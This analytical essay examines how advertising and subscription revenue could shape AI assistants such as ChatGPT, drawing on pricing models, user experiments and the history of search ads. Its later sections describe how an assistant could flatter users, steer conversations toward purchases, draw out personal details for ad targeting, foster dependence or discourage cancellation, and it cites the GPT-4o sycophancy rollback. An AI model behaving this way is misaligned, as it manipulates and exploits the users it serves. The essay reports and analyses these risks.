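The access argument accepts inequality of independence in order to reduce inequality of capability. But ChatGPT's free users are worse off in both respects, since they see ads and get Luna while subscribers get GPT-6.2. At most, the ads have given them a larger allowance of the weaker model. Claude's free plan has no ads, but it has a smaller allowance and lacks many features.

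Which is better depends on what the person wants to do. A student with 50 short algebra questions a night gains a lot from unlimited messages. Someone who wants to ask five careful questions about consolidating debts may fit them into Claude's allowance, and has more to lose from an answer that favours a lender. The second case is becoming more common on ad-supported plans. On 2 October, OpenAI opened its Finances feature to Free and Go users in the United States, who can connect their financial accounts and ask for ways to save.

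Paying to avoid ads takes a larger share of a poorer user's income. The cheapest paid ChatGPT plan without ads is Plus, and a year of it at the American price is 9% of an average Indian income. People who can't afford a plan can at least choose between seeing ads and getting fewer messages. That option would matter more if OpenAI published how many messages users give up by refusing ads.

People can also notice a usage limit or a smaller model much more easily than a biased answer. If OpenAI's rule of answer independence holds, ads don't bias the answers, and free users give up only some attention and privacy. If it fails, a bad recommendation for a $50 purchase does more harm to someone with $100 left that month than to a subscriber who pays $200 a month.

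### The comparison with television and search

Defenders of advertising can reply that television and web search also offered free access in exchange for ads, and that most people were better off for it. Commercials paid for programmes that anyone with a television could watch, and ads made Google Search free to a schoolchild in Lagos as well as a banker in London. If either had charged a subscription from the start, poor people would have been the first to go without. The ads also did not make search useless to the people who used it for free.

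Advertising doesn't always leave poor people worse off, but older ad-funded services treated rich and poor more equally than AI assistants do. Schoolchildren and bankers used the same search engine and saw ads on the same kind of page. Broadcast television gave rich and poor viewers the same programmes with the same interruptions. Nobody could pay to avoid the ads, so people with influence had their own reasons to complain when ads became misleading or took up too much of the hour. With ChatGPT, the journalists, officials and executives who might complain can move to an ad-free plan for $20.

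Unlike an AI assistant's developer, a broadcaster paid nothing extra to serve each additional viewer, so it had no reason to give poorer households a worse service.

Search also gives some support to the worry about influence. Payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, advertised heavily beside searches by people short of money until Google banned such ads in 2016. Reaching someone who is broke is worth far more to these lenders than to a hotel chain. The ban is evidence for both sides, since advertising did reach vulnerable people with harmful offers, but the company that profited from it eventually stopped it.

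Television has since moved towards the assistants' model, with streaming services charging more for plans without commercials. Google's $19.99 plan includes both a better assistant, Gemini 4 Neon, and a version of YouTube with no ads on most videos.

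## How adding advertising changes the other plans and their prices

Advertising on a free or cheap plan also affects people who pay for an ad-free plan. Subscribers can switch to a cheaper plan, so the price a developer can charge for its best plan depends on how good the cheaper ones are. The developer can charge more for the same ad-free service if ads make the cheaper plans worse, but it may have to charge less if ad money makes them better.

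### Why a developer may keep a cheap plan poor

Suppose an assistant has two possible customers and serving them costs nothing. A professional would pay up to $40 a month for the full plan and $25 for a basic one. A student would pay up to $8 for either.

- If the developer sells only the full plan at $40, it earns $40 and the student gets nothing.
- If it adds the basic plan at $8, the professional could switch and keep $17 of benefit. To prevent that, the developer has to cut the full plan to $23, and it earns $31 in total.
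- If it makes the basic plan worse, so that the professional values it at only $10 and the student at $6, it can charge $6 for it. The professional would now keep only $4 by switching, so the full plan can cost $36 and the developer earns $42.

The developer therefore earns most by deliberately giving the student a poor plan. Inference costs are one reason to limit cheap plans, but a developer would have reason to limit them even if answers cost nothing, because subscribers to more expensive plans might otherwise switch down. The professional keeps some benefit only because the developer can't tell which customers would pay more, and economists call this benefit an "information rent".

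Ads discourage subscribers from switching to a cheaper plan by making that plan less attractive, and they also bring in money. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, analyse services such as Netflix and newspapers, which sell access and also show ads. In their model, the company attaches an ad to everything it offers the customers least willing to pay. If two ads earn the same amount, it shows these customers the more annoying one to discourage others from switching down. They also find that more profitable advertising can reduce a company's investment in quality, because the company then earns more by giving people on cheap plans more content, and good content there would tempt subscribers to switch.

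Some people respond to a worse free plan by paying. *Hit the GAS* (Gutt, Mehta and Quinn, 2026) cites a field experiment on the music service Pandora in which free users who heard more ads listened less, and more of them subscribed. The experiment shows that making a free plan worse could increase subscriptions, but not that any AI developer has done so for this reason.

### The model of Ji, Xu and Feng

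Ji and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI assistant. In their model, a user's net benefit from a plan is

θq(1 − δα) − T

- q is the quality that the developer supplies, through a better model, more reasoning or more messages.
- α is the intensity of advertising, from 0 for none to 1 for the most that the product's design allows.
- δ is the share of quality that advertising at full intensity destroys. Ads could do this by biasing a recommendation, or by making people hold back private details that would have improved the answer.
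- θ is how much this person would pay for a unit of useful quality, from 0 to 1.
- T is the price of the plan.

The useful quality of a plan is therefore q(1 − δα). The developer's advertising revenue from one user is

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

λ measures how much ad revenue rises with the quality of the service, for instance because a more capable model predicts more accurately what the user wants to buy. The term with r is ad revenue that doesn't depend on quality, and it grows by less with each additional ad. Supplying quality q costs q²/2, so doubling the quality quadruples the cost.

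The developer cannot see anyone's θ, so people choose their own plans. To keep a person from switching to a plan designed for people with a lower θ, the developer must leave them a net benefit equal to the useful quality of all such plans, added up from 0 to the person's own θ. If the developer improves one plan, it must therefore leave a larger net benefit to everyone with a higher θ than the people that plan is designed for.

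If people's θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the developer's best choice for each θ is the q and α that maximize

(2θ − 1)q(1 − δα) + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The factor 2θ − 1 is the virtual value from the access argument, which is negative for people below one half.

With advertising, users fall into as many as four groups. Those least willing to pay see full advertising and get no useful service. The second group also sees full advertising but gets useful service for a small fee. The third group pays more and sees fewer ads. Those most willing to pay have the highest fee and see no ads.

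In the main model, users pay something even for the useful plans with full advertising, so advertising finances a plan more like ChatGPT Go than ChatGPT Free. A variant with three groups of users produces a useful free plan for a group that would pay nothing.

### A worked example

This example applies these formulas to illustrative numbers that do not come from the paper. Let δ = 0.5, so that full advertising destroys half of the quality supplied. Let λ and r both be 0.2, and let θ be spread evenly from 0 to 1.

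Under subscription alone, the developer supplies quality 2θ − 1, and people with θ below 0.5 get nothing. With full advertising, the best quality is (2θ − 1)(1 − δ) + λ, or θ − 0.3, so useful service starts at θ = 0.3. The developer starts reducing ads at θ = 0.7, above which the damage they do, (2θ − 1)δ, exceeds λ. It removes them all at about θ = 0.93, where even the first ad would lose it money.

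| User's θ | Useful quality, subscription only | Price | Net benefit | Useful quality, with advertising | Price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.0675 | 0.0225 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.332 | 0.200 | 0.066 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

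Advertising benefits the 40% of people between 0.3 and 0.7, including the 20% between 0.3 and 0.5 who had no useful service before. The 30% below 0.3 are no better or worse off, since they had nothing before and still have nothing useful. The 30% above 0.7 are worse off.

Some people gain from a lower price even though their assistant becomes less useful. The developer gives the person at 0.6 a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2, but ads destroy half of it, so the assistant is less useful than before. This person still gains because the price falls by more than a third. Only people between 0.3 and about 0.57 get a more useful assistant than they had under subscription alone.

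The person on the top plan has the same ad-free service as before but pays 0.80 for it instead of 0.75. The developer can charge more because ads have made the middle plans worse, so switching down is less tempting. When λ is at most 1 − δ, as it is here, the formulas give a top price of 0.75 + r/4, where r is the part of advertising's profitability that doesn't depend on quality. If advertisers paid more for every view, r would rise, and so would the price of the ad-free plan.

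More harmful ads can also widen access in this model. Useful service starts at 0.4 if ads do no damage (δ = 0), but at 0.3 if δ = 0.5. Damage makes the cheap plan less attractive to people who would otherwise buy an expensive one, so the developer risks less by offering it to more people. However, the cheap plan is a worse product than it would be with harmless ads.

Users' total net benefit is 0.0417 under subscription alone and 0.0345 with advertising, a fall of about 17%. The developer's profit roughly doubles, from 0.083 to 0.169. Ji and colleagues show that, under their main assumptions, advertising always increases the combined benefit to users and the developer, but may raise or lower the total benefit to users.

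ChatGPT's prices don't yet show the increase that the model predicts for more expensive plans. Plus cost $20 a month in the United States when ads began and still did ten months later. This is weak evidence against the model, because companies seldom change a well-known price and OpenAI was improving both its free and paid plans during those months.

### Limits on ads, and cheaper computing

A limit on advertising has two opposing effects in the model. It reduces the damage that ads do, but it also takes away revenue that made it worthwhile to serve people with a low θ. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.18, Ji and colleagues find that users do best under a moderate cap:

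| Limit on advertising | Total net benefit to users |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0316 |
| Cap at 78% of full intensity | 0.0490 |
| Complete ban | 0.0417 |

The cap makes cheap plans more useful, so the developer must leave subscribers more benefit to keep them from switching down. Two conditions weaken this argument for regulation. First, the example assumes that ads at full intensity destroy 90% of an assistant's usefulness, far more than anyone has shown for a labelled box under an answer. Second, wherever some people get no useful service, slightly tightening a limit from its maximum leaves users worse off in total. In the worked example with δ = 0.5, a small reduction from full advertising would therefore leave users worse off overall. A complete ban would leave them better off in total than no limit, though the people between 0.3 and 0.5 would lose their service.

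A cap on advertising also never raises the developer's profit, because it only limits the developer's choices. Ji and colleagues find that setting the cap slightly below the level the developer would otherwise choose can increase the combined gains of users and the developer only if ads reduce quality by more than about 96%.

When computing gets cheaper, the developer offers higher quality and shows fewer ads. Ads do more harm to a better service, so in the middle plans the harm outweighs the ad revenue sooner. If the cost of quality halved in the worked example, the ad-free group would grow from 7% of users to about 15%. Total ad revenue could still rise, because the remaining ads would appear beside better answers and earn more. Ji and colleagues give a numerical example in which each improvement in quality adds less to ad revenue than the last. Halving the cost of quality in that example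 raises total ad revenue by 3.6%, although no user sees more ads. They don't find that every fall in cost has this effect.

However, useful service still starts at 0.3 no matter how cheap computing becomes, because a useful plan for the people below that point would still tempt others to switch down to it. If the model is right about this, falling costs alone will not lead a profit-seeking monopolist to serve everyone.

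Strong advertising returns can also make plans merge. In the three-group variant, raising λ first gives the lowest group a useful plan of its own. Raising it further gives the upper two groups the same maximum quality and the same ads, and eventually does so for all three, so nobody will pay extra for a different plan. ChatGPT Free and Go have similarly moved closer together, and now share a model and unlimited everyday text, but advertising is unlikely to be the main cause. In Ji and colleagues' numerical example, all three plans merge only when a unit of quality earns 1.27 from advertisers, more than the keenest user would pay for it, whereas ChatGPT's ads bring in a few dollars per user a year. Cheaper computing and competition from Google are more plausible explanations.

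### Whether the assumptions fit AI assistants

#### Willingness to pay and need

The model measures benefit by what people would pay, so someone who needs help with a court summons but can spare only $5 counts for less than a hobbyist who would spend $50 on making pictures. The people who gain from advertising in the worked example have a low or middling θ, and some have a low θ because they are poor.

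The losses in the example are about 3.7 times the gains, so the total rises instead of falling if a dollar of benefit is worth more than 3.7 times as much to the people who gain as to those who lose. It isn't unusual to judge that it is when the people who gain live on $15,000 a year and those who lose live on $100,000. But a low θ can also mean that a rich person has little use for an assistant, and the model does not distinguish such people from poor ones. Weighting the gains more heavily also doesn't help people with θ below 0.3, who get no useful service with or without ads.

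The main version also assumes that ads earn the same from every user on a given plan, whatever their θ. In practice, advertisers pay far more to reach people with money. Suppose instead that the extra ad revenue per unit of quality rises from 0.025 for a person at θ = 0 to 0.375 for a person at θ = 1, a fifteenfold gap like the one between Facebook's richest and poorest regions, with the average still 0.2. Useful service would then start at a θ of about 0.35 instead of 0.3, so advertising would bring in 15% of the population instead of 20%. It would also become profitable to show some ads even to the people with the highest θ, because advertisers most want to reach the users who are most willing to pay to avoid ads.

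#### Competition

The model has one seller, but an unhappy ChatGPT subscriber can move to Claude or Gemini. Ji and colleagues approximate competition by making the developer give some weight to users' benefit as well as to its own profit. The four groups remain in the same order, and more profitable ads still raise the price of ad-free plans, but advertising's contribution to access changes more. With a weight of one half, subscriptions alone would serve everyone above a third in the worked example, and advertising would extend service down to about 0.07. With a full weight of one, subscriptions alone would reach everybody, so advertising couldn't add anyone. Ji and colleagues caution that this calculation doesn't predict how rival companies would set prices.

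*Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 2005), an older paper, treats competition more directly. It models two channels that viewers watch for free. A channel can win viewers from its rival only by showing fewer ads, and if both offered the same kind of programme, this competition would drive advertising to zero. When programmes are close substitutes, there may be too little advertising for society as a whole, because advertisers also benefit from reaching customers, but there is too much when viewers find ads annoying enough.

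Competition should therefore limit the number of ads in ChatGPT, as long as its rivals are similar and carry none. But in Anderson and Coate's model, a broadcaster considers viewers' annoyance only to the extent that it makes them leave. People would switch assistants over a banner that fills half the screen, but not over an answer slightly biased towards a sponsor if they couldn't detect the bias, so competition is a much weaker protection against biased answers, the main harm in the loyalty argument.

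Anderson and Coate also find that letting channels charge viewers can reduce the total benefit to society. That result applies poorly to AI assistants because, unlike broadcasts, they cost more to run with each additional user.

Peitz and Valletti (2008, *Content and advertising in the media*) compare free television with pay television that also carries ads. They find that free channels show more ads than pay channels if viewers strongly dislike ads, and that free channels tend to offer programmes that are more alike. By this reasoning, a developer that already earns money from subscribers should be under less pressure to fill its product with ads than one funded only by advertising. That pressure could increase for OpenAI, which expects advertising to grow from a few percent of its revenue to $100 billion a year by 2030.

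Recent work on streaming is more favourable to mixed plans than the worked example is. *Hit the GAS* combines a theoretical model with survey data on video services. The best possible menu of plans would earn 20% more than subscriptions alone and 148% more than advertising alone, and offering just a free plan with ads and a paid plan without them would earn nearly as much. Viewers as a group would do about as well with either menu as with subscriptions alone, and about 45% better than with advertising alone. That study holds service quality fixed. In Ji and colleagues' model, the developer also changes the quality of each plan when it adds ads, which can make users worse off in another way.

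#### The missing free plan

OpenAI and Anthropic already had useful free plans without ads when the debate began, so the extra fifth of the population in the worked example may mostly be people who already had an assistant. A model with one seller, where everyone chooses only once, leaves out the main commercial reasons for offering free plans without ads, which are to keep people away from rivals and to turn them into subscribers later.

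*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* compares the revenue from showing an ad now with the revenue from a subscription later. The more a subscription costs, the more the developer loses when an ad delays it, so a higher price gives the developer more reason to show ad-free answers to people who are close to subscribing.

Ji and colleagues also assume that the developer announces its plans and keeps to them. They acknowledge that users may find this hard to check when the harm comes from sponsored answers or the use of their data. If the developer quietly increased advertising after users had chosen their plans, they could end up worse off than they are in the model, though the developer might hold back for fear of damaging its reputation.

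### What people choose when an ad-supported plan appears

*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, published in July 2026, tested how people react to different sets of plans in four online experiments with 1,063 participants. In the first, about 300 Americans imagined that ChatGPT was introducing new plans and picked the one they preferred. One group chose between a $20 subscription and a free plan with an older model, limited abilities and no ads. The other group could also choose a free plan with regular ads and the full abilities of the latest model.

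| Plan | Chosen from two plans | Chosen from three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Free, limited, no ads | 66.3% | 18.2% |
| Free, full abilities, with ads | Not offered | 70.2% |
| $20 a month, no ads | 33.7% | 11.6% |

The ad-supported plan attracted most of the free users, but it also cut the share choosing the subscription by two thirds. Existing subscribers to AI services reacted the same way. Of the 16 who saw two plans, 14 chose the subscription, compared with 13 of the 33 who saw three. The samples are small, but the result fits the theory that a good cheap plan draws people away from an expensive one.

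By a rough calculation, subscriptions would bring in $674 a month per 100 people with two plans and $231 with three. To make up the difference, ads would have to earn about $6.30 a month, or $76 a year, from each person on the ad-supported plan. That is about 30 times the $2.50 a year per user that ChatGPT's ads were earning at their December peak. Facebook earned nearly $76 per North American user in a single quarter, so a mature advertising business in a rich country could earn this much, but OpenAI today could not.

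The second experiment, with 302 Americans, added a $10 plan with ads. The share preferring the $20 subscription was 28.7% when people saw only the free plan and the subscription, and 18.8% when they saw all four plans. The researchers conclude that offering two plans with ads protects subscription revenue, but their design doesn't establish this. They also made the free plan with ads less attractive than in the first experiment, by placing an ad after every search and removing early access to new features. Fewer people left the subscription than in the first experiment, and either the added $10 plan or the less attractive free plan could explain why. The $10 plan, which resembles ChatGPT Go, had the lowest average rating of the four.

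The other two experiments, with British participants, tested the ads themselves. Whether an ad was text, a picture or a video made no measurable difference to how people rated the search experience, although the "video" was a still image. When ads delayed the search results, people gave slightly better ratings with 30-second ads than with 6-second ones. They gave the best ratings when short ads ran before or after the searches instead of interrupting them.

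All of these choices were hypothetical, and many more people picked a subscription than would pay for one. In the first experiment, about a third picked a subscription when there were two plans, while roughly one in 24 of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. Participants typically had household or personal incomes between $50,000 and $75,000, so the results are weak evidence about people who cannot afford $20 a month.

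The popular plan also combined free access with the latest model at full strength, which no OpenAI plan does. ChatGPT's free users see ads and get the smallest model. Computing costs alone would explain giving them the smallest model, but so would a wish to keep subscribers from choosing the free plan, as most participants did when it included the best model.

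## How advertising and subscription income could each bias an assistant

An advertising incentive affects an assistant's answers only if someone at the company acts on it or an automatic process responds to it. Anthropic's example of a person who tells an assistant they have trouble sleeping is useful for examining how this could happen. Worry, caffeine, a noisy street, an illness or an old mattress can all keep people awake, and only some of these lead to a purchase. But sometimes the mattress is the problem, so an assistant that mentions it isn't necessarily biased.

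### Sponsored content inside answers

The crudest way for advertising to bias an assistant would be to sell places in its answers. A mattress company would pay, and the model would recommend its mattress. OpenAI's staff would have to connect the advertising system to the model that writes the answers, agree prices with advertisers and break the company's rule that ads must not influence answers. Many people would know, including the advertisers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems, and ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its answer unless the user shares it. Altman said in 2025 that letting advertisers pay for a higher ranking would be "catastrophic", according to Search Engine Journal.

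A labelled ad below the answer doesn't require any of this, but it creates a subtler motive. Many advertisers pay by the click, and the answer affects whether the reader clicks. A mattress ad will probably do better under an explanation of how a sagging mattress disturbs sleep than under one about caffeine. Advertisers were bidding around $3 to $5 a click in June, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). One extra click therefore earns more than the $2.50 a year that ads would bring in from an average user even at the Cyber Monday rate.

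Advertising income could bias an assistant even if nobody intends it to. Developers commonly test new versions of a model on some users before releasing them to everyone. Suppose two versions get equally good ratings, but one mentions things to buy slightly more often and earns 1% more from ads. If ads bring in $3 billion a year, that is an extra $30 million. If the people choosing between the versions can see the revenue figures, they have a reason to pick the one that earns more. After a dozen such choices, the assistant could be mentioning things to buy noticeably more often, even though no advertiser had paid for an answer.

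To prevent this, a developer can keep advertising results out of the training data and the tests used to choose which model to release. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness would rule out the problem if it covers release decisions as well as training. In its description of the separate systems, OpenAI doesn't say whether the staff who choose between models see revenue figures.

A bias introduced in training would also affect people who use the same model without seeing ads, including free users who turn ads off. Comparing answers with ads on and off would therefore reveal only a bias that OpenAI added when the model was answering. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that users without access to the training process cannot check whether it has tilted answers towards a product.

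### Questions that lead to a purchase

An assistant can steer a conversation without recommending anything. "How old is your mattress?" and "What do you think about when you lie awake?" are both sensible replies to someone who can't sleep, but the first is more likely to end in a sale.

Perplexity tried selling sponsored follow-up questions, which openly let advertising influence what an assistant suggests. Its first advertisers included Indeed and Whole Foods, and prices were above $50 per thousand views, according to a blog by Ungureanu. A hidden version would require engineers to train the assistant's suggested questions on what people later click or buy. They could do this without meaning to favour advertisers, by treating a click on a suggested question as a sign that it was useful. Keeping advertising data away from the model would remove the direct link between advertising and suggestions,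 but training on clicks could still favour questions about shopping.

Labelled ads give the developer a reason to prefer topics that advertisers pay more to appear beside. That reason is weaker when advertisers will pay to appear beside any conversation, because OpenAI then gains little by changing the subject. The marketing-software firm SE Ranking collected 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on about 26% of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). About 14% of the ads were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to a random one. As ads are matched more closely to prompts, OpenAI will gain more by changing the subject.

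### Longer and more frequent conversations

Labelled ads alone can make it profitable to prolong a conversation. By the earlier estimate, one ad view covers the cost of about 14 short messages, so the extra messages make a profit if more than one in 14 carries an ad.

Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* reports that 66.3% of ChatGPT's ads appear after the user's second prompt or later. OpenAI would therefore lose about two thirds of its ad views if every conversation ended after one answer. The figure doesn't show that OpenAI saves its ads for long conversations, since most messages may come after the first one anyway.

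A good reply to the person who can't sleep might just suggest a few things to try and advise seeing a doctor if the problem lasts. The incentive would change that reply only if a product team adopted messages, minutes or visits as a target, or trained the model on them. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent, repeated in *Ads in ChatGPT*, is meant to prevent this. But the incentive extends beyond time spent. Anthropic's objection to separate ads mentions both how long people use an assistant and how often they return, and OpenAI could keep its promise while trying to get people to visit every day.

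Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned over the ads, raised this problem in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She cited reports that OpenAI was already optimizing for daily active users, and thought it was probably doing so by making the model more flattering. Those reports came before ChatGPT earned anything from ads, so ad revenue can't have caused the optimization, although plans for ads might have contributed.

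### What people disclose

Hitzig worried most about ads that draw on what people have told ChatGPT. People created this "archive of human candor" partly because they thought the chatbot had no ulterior agenda.

Using a conversation about recipes to advertise groceries does little harm. The danger is that an ad could reach someone when they are vulnerable, or that the assistant could start drawing out personal details because they make ads more profitable. Drawing out details would require OpenAI to reward the model for what it learns about users. A labelled ad can work from the current conversation alone, as it does for users who turn personalization off. But better predictions about users earn more money, so the developer has a reason to use more of what it knows about them even when ads are separate from the assistant's answers.

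OpenAI relies mainly on rules about where ads can appear. The November version of its *Ad policies* bars ads from conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship, though a passing reference doesn't necessarily count. Someone who asks for general tips on sleeping better could apparently see an ad for bedding or, in the United States, for a supplement or a wearable device from an approved company, but someone who has been lying awake since their father died should see none. Ordinary insomnia falls between these cases, and OpenAI's software has to decide whether to allow an ad. The NYU Stern center questioned whether a language model could make such distinctions reliably across billions of personal questions.

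The placement rules cover the conversation in which an ad appears, but they don't specify whether OpenAI can use a sensitive conversation to choose an ad for a later one. The person who can't sleep might mention having lost their job, then ask a week later for help with a household budget. Approved lenders can advertise personal loans, and the remembered job loss would help OpenAI decide whether to show this person one of their ads. OpenAI could prevent this by excluding sensitive chats from ad selection entirely, and users can prevent it by turning off personalization.

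### Hitzig's argument that the rules will loosen

Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left on the Monday the company's ad test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. She expected the first ads to follow the company's rules, but objected that later ones might not, because ad income would give OpenAI strong reasons to override those rules.

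This could happen without anyone deciding to abandon the rules. Once ad revenue is part of the budget, managers have targets to meet. They can measure what a rule costs in dollars, but trust is hard to measure and may fall slowly. So staff try a slightly looser rule on some users, see no change in trust, and adopt it. The next test starts from the looser rule, so steps that each look harmless can add up to a large change. The unchanged trust measures that OpenAI cited when it expanded its ads in March are a sensible check, but they wouldn't reliably catch a slow decline.

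A labelled ad is enough to start this process, because a company can set targets for any ad income. Digiday reports that the research firm eMarketer expects ChatGPT's revenue per query to rise about twentyfold, from 0.2 cents in 2026 to 4.1 cents in 2030. Higher prices could account for part of that increase, but showing more ads and loosening the rules would be the quickest ways to raise revenue.

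OpenAI's other income counters the pressure for now. If a scandal over biased answers cost the company 1% of the roughly $47 billion a year it earns from other sources, it would lose about $470 million, or 16% of its ad revenue even at the Cyber Monday rate, so breaking the rule on answers would not be worth the risk. If ads grew to half of revenue, the same 1% loss would equal only 1% of ad revenue, and the risk would look more worthwhile. This supports Hitzig's point about timing, since the rules are easiest to keep at the beginning.

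Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. The company promised users control over their data and votes on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that it had made private information public through privacy changes it presented as giving users more control. The privacy changes are the better example, because Facebook ended the votes in 2012 after turnout fell far short of the 30% it required, and low turnout may explain that decision as well as advertising does.

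### What happened to web search

Web search is the closest precedent for an ad-funded assistant, because people also rely on it for answers. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which describes the first version of Google, Brin and Page (1998) predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which they thought a search company would struggle to justify to companies paying for phone ads. They had also noticed that a major search engine failed to return an airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name, when the airline was paying for an ad on that search.

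Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtle bias, such as a small ranking bonus for friendly companies and a small penalty for competitors. Google, which came to earn most of its income from advertising, later did something similar. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping service a prominent place in search results while demoting rival services, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Shops paid to appear in Google's service, so advertising income was at stake. But the case was about Google favouring its own product, which a company without ads might also do.

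The ad labels give a more detailed record. Google originally marked the ads above its results with a shaded background, which Google (2007) changed from blue to yellow. At the same time, it stopped counting clicks anywhere in the box and required a click on the ad's top line, which probably reduced accidental clicks and so cost it some revenue. Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* traces what followed:

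- In 2013 Google made the yellow paler, and at the end of the year it began replacing the shading with a small yellow "Ad" label.
- In 2016 the label became green, the same colour as the web addresses in both ads and ordinary results.
- In 2019, on phones, it became plain black text without a border.
- In January 2020 Google brought the black label to computers, in a design that made ads and ordinary results look very alike. After an outcry it almost immediately began testing alternatives.

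Regulators had noticed the trend by 2013. That June, the FTC's Mary Engle wrote to search companies that the features separating ads from results had become "less noticeable to consumers", according to Dice's *FTC to Search Engines* (2013). The FTC warned that failing to distinguish ads clearly from results could be deceptive. Google's labels still became fainter over the next six years.

After years of becoming less clear, Google's ad labels became clearer again. Google introduced a bold "Sponsored" label on its own line, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label*. It then introduced a larger heading that stays on screen as people scroll, with a button to hide the ads. Google shows at most four text ads in each group.

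Ad load is harder to trace. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* calls Google's search ads more intrusive "quarter by quarter", but gives no measurements. The 2024 US ruling that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly is better evidence of how hidden changes can raise revenue. The judge found that Google had raised the price of text ads through "barely perceptible" changes to its auctions, according to AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286-page search antitrust ruling against Google*. Passages quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* describe harm to advertisers, who paid more and got less information, but don't show that Google sold places in its unpaid results.

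Altman once argued that Google's ads depended on "doing badly for the user", according to Search Engine Journal. The history of search supports the narrower claim that Google put ads ahead of users in its page design, through small changes, and in its ad auctions, which few people could observe. It quickly backed away from its desktop redesign because everyone could see it. Users of an assistant can see when an ad gets larger, but not when the assistant starts mentioning a product, such as mattresses, more often.

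### What OpenAI has changed since launch

OpenAI loosened many of its advertising conditions within ten months. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* recorded several of the original conditions, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| | February 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Logged-in adults | Logged-out users too |
| Position | Below the answer | Also shown while ChatGPT makes an image |
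| Choice of ad | Most relevant first | Relevance, expected results and advertisers' bids |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | No ads near regulated topics | Ads allowed unless the conversation is sensitive |
| Health and finance advertisers | Excluded | Some approved in the United States |
| Political ads | Excluded | Excluded |
| Payment for influence on answers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Plus and Pro | No ads | No ads |

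The ads have also become larger. OpenAI introduced carousels of several products in August and, in October, a card that fills more of the conversation's width on computers (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*).

The ads have also become more frequent. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that American users of the mobile app saw 163% more ads per hour in August than in April, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads pass $1bn run rate as financial services spend triples*. That is an average rise of about 27% a month, which a person might not notice from one month to the next. Sensor Tower bases its figures on a panel and its own models, and April was early in the test, when OpenAI was showing few ads.

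OpenAI also gained new income after loosening its ad rules. In April it stopped blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice by default, and in May it began admitting more financial companies, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. Financial services' share of American ad spending on ChatGPT rose from 2% in April to 13% in August, when four of the ten biggest spenders were financial companies. Those numbers would give a manager good reason to consider lifting more exclusions.

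SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the commercial prompts in its healthcare category, but Search Engine Journal explains that this doesn't show a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, because the prompts were shopping questions, not personal conversations about illness. Search Engine Journal is more critical of OpenAI's launch post, which still said in August that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". OpenAI had updated the post that month to add new countries but left the outdated sentence in place.

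OpenAI also tightened some of its rules. It published fuller standards for reviewing ads in May and for advertisers' conduct in July, and its November rules explicitly bar ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Most of the rules it loosened were conditions of its test rather than principles.

Hitzig's prediction has only partly come true so far. Ads now reach more people, in more places and closer to sensitive subjects, as she would expect. But OpenAI has kept its rule that ads must not influence answers, which matters most to the loyalty argument. After ten months, it is too early to tell whether OpenAI is expanding ads carefully or starting to erode its rules.

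### How subscriptions could bias an assistant

Subscribers can cancel, so the developer has to keep them convinced that the service is worth the fee, which isn't always the same as helping them. For example, the standard treatment for long-term insomnia can include spending less time in bed for a while. This is unpleasant, and a subscriber might prefer an assistant that sympathizes and suggests herbal tea.

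An assistant can flatter users even when it carries no ads. In April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT had ads, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI attributed this partly to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up ratings. Subscriptions may not have been the cause either, since a developer could make the same mistake while trying to measure helpfulness. But a company that loses money when users cancel has less reason to correct flattery that they enjoy.

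Subscriptions can also reward dependence. Someone who talks to an assistant every night instead of sleeping, and has told it years of personal history, is unlikely to cancel. Under OpenAI's current rules, a conversation that shows unhealthy dependence should carry no ads, so it should earn nothing directly from advertisers, but a subscription brings in the same $20 from that person as from anyone else. The developer could reduce this problem by training the assistant to encourage other sources of help and by judging it on how users are doing months later, but both are harder than counting renewals.

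Companies can also keep subscribers by making it hard to leave. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without clear consent and made cancelling difficult. An assistant that handles its own customer service could discourage people from cancelling more persuasively than a web page could.

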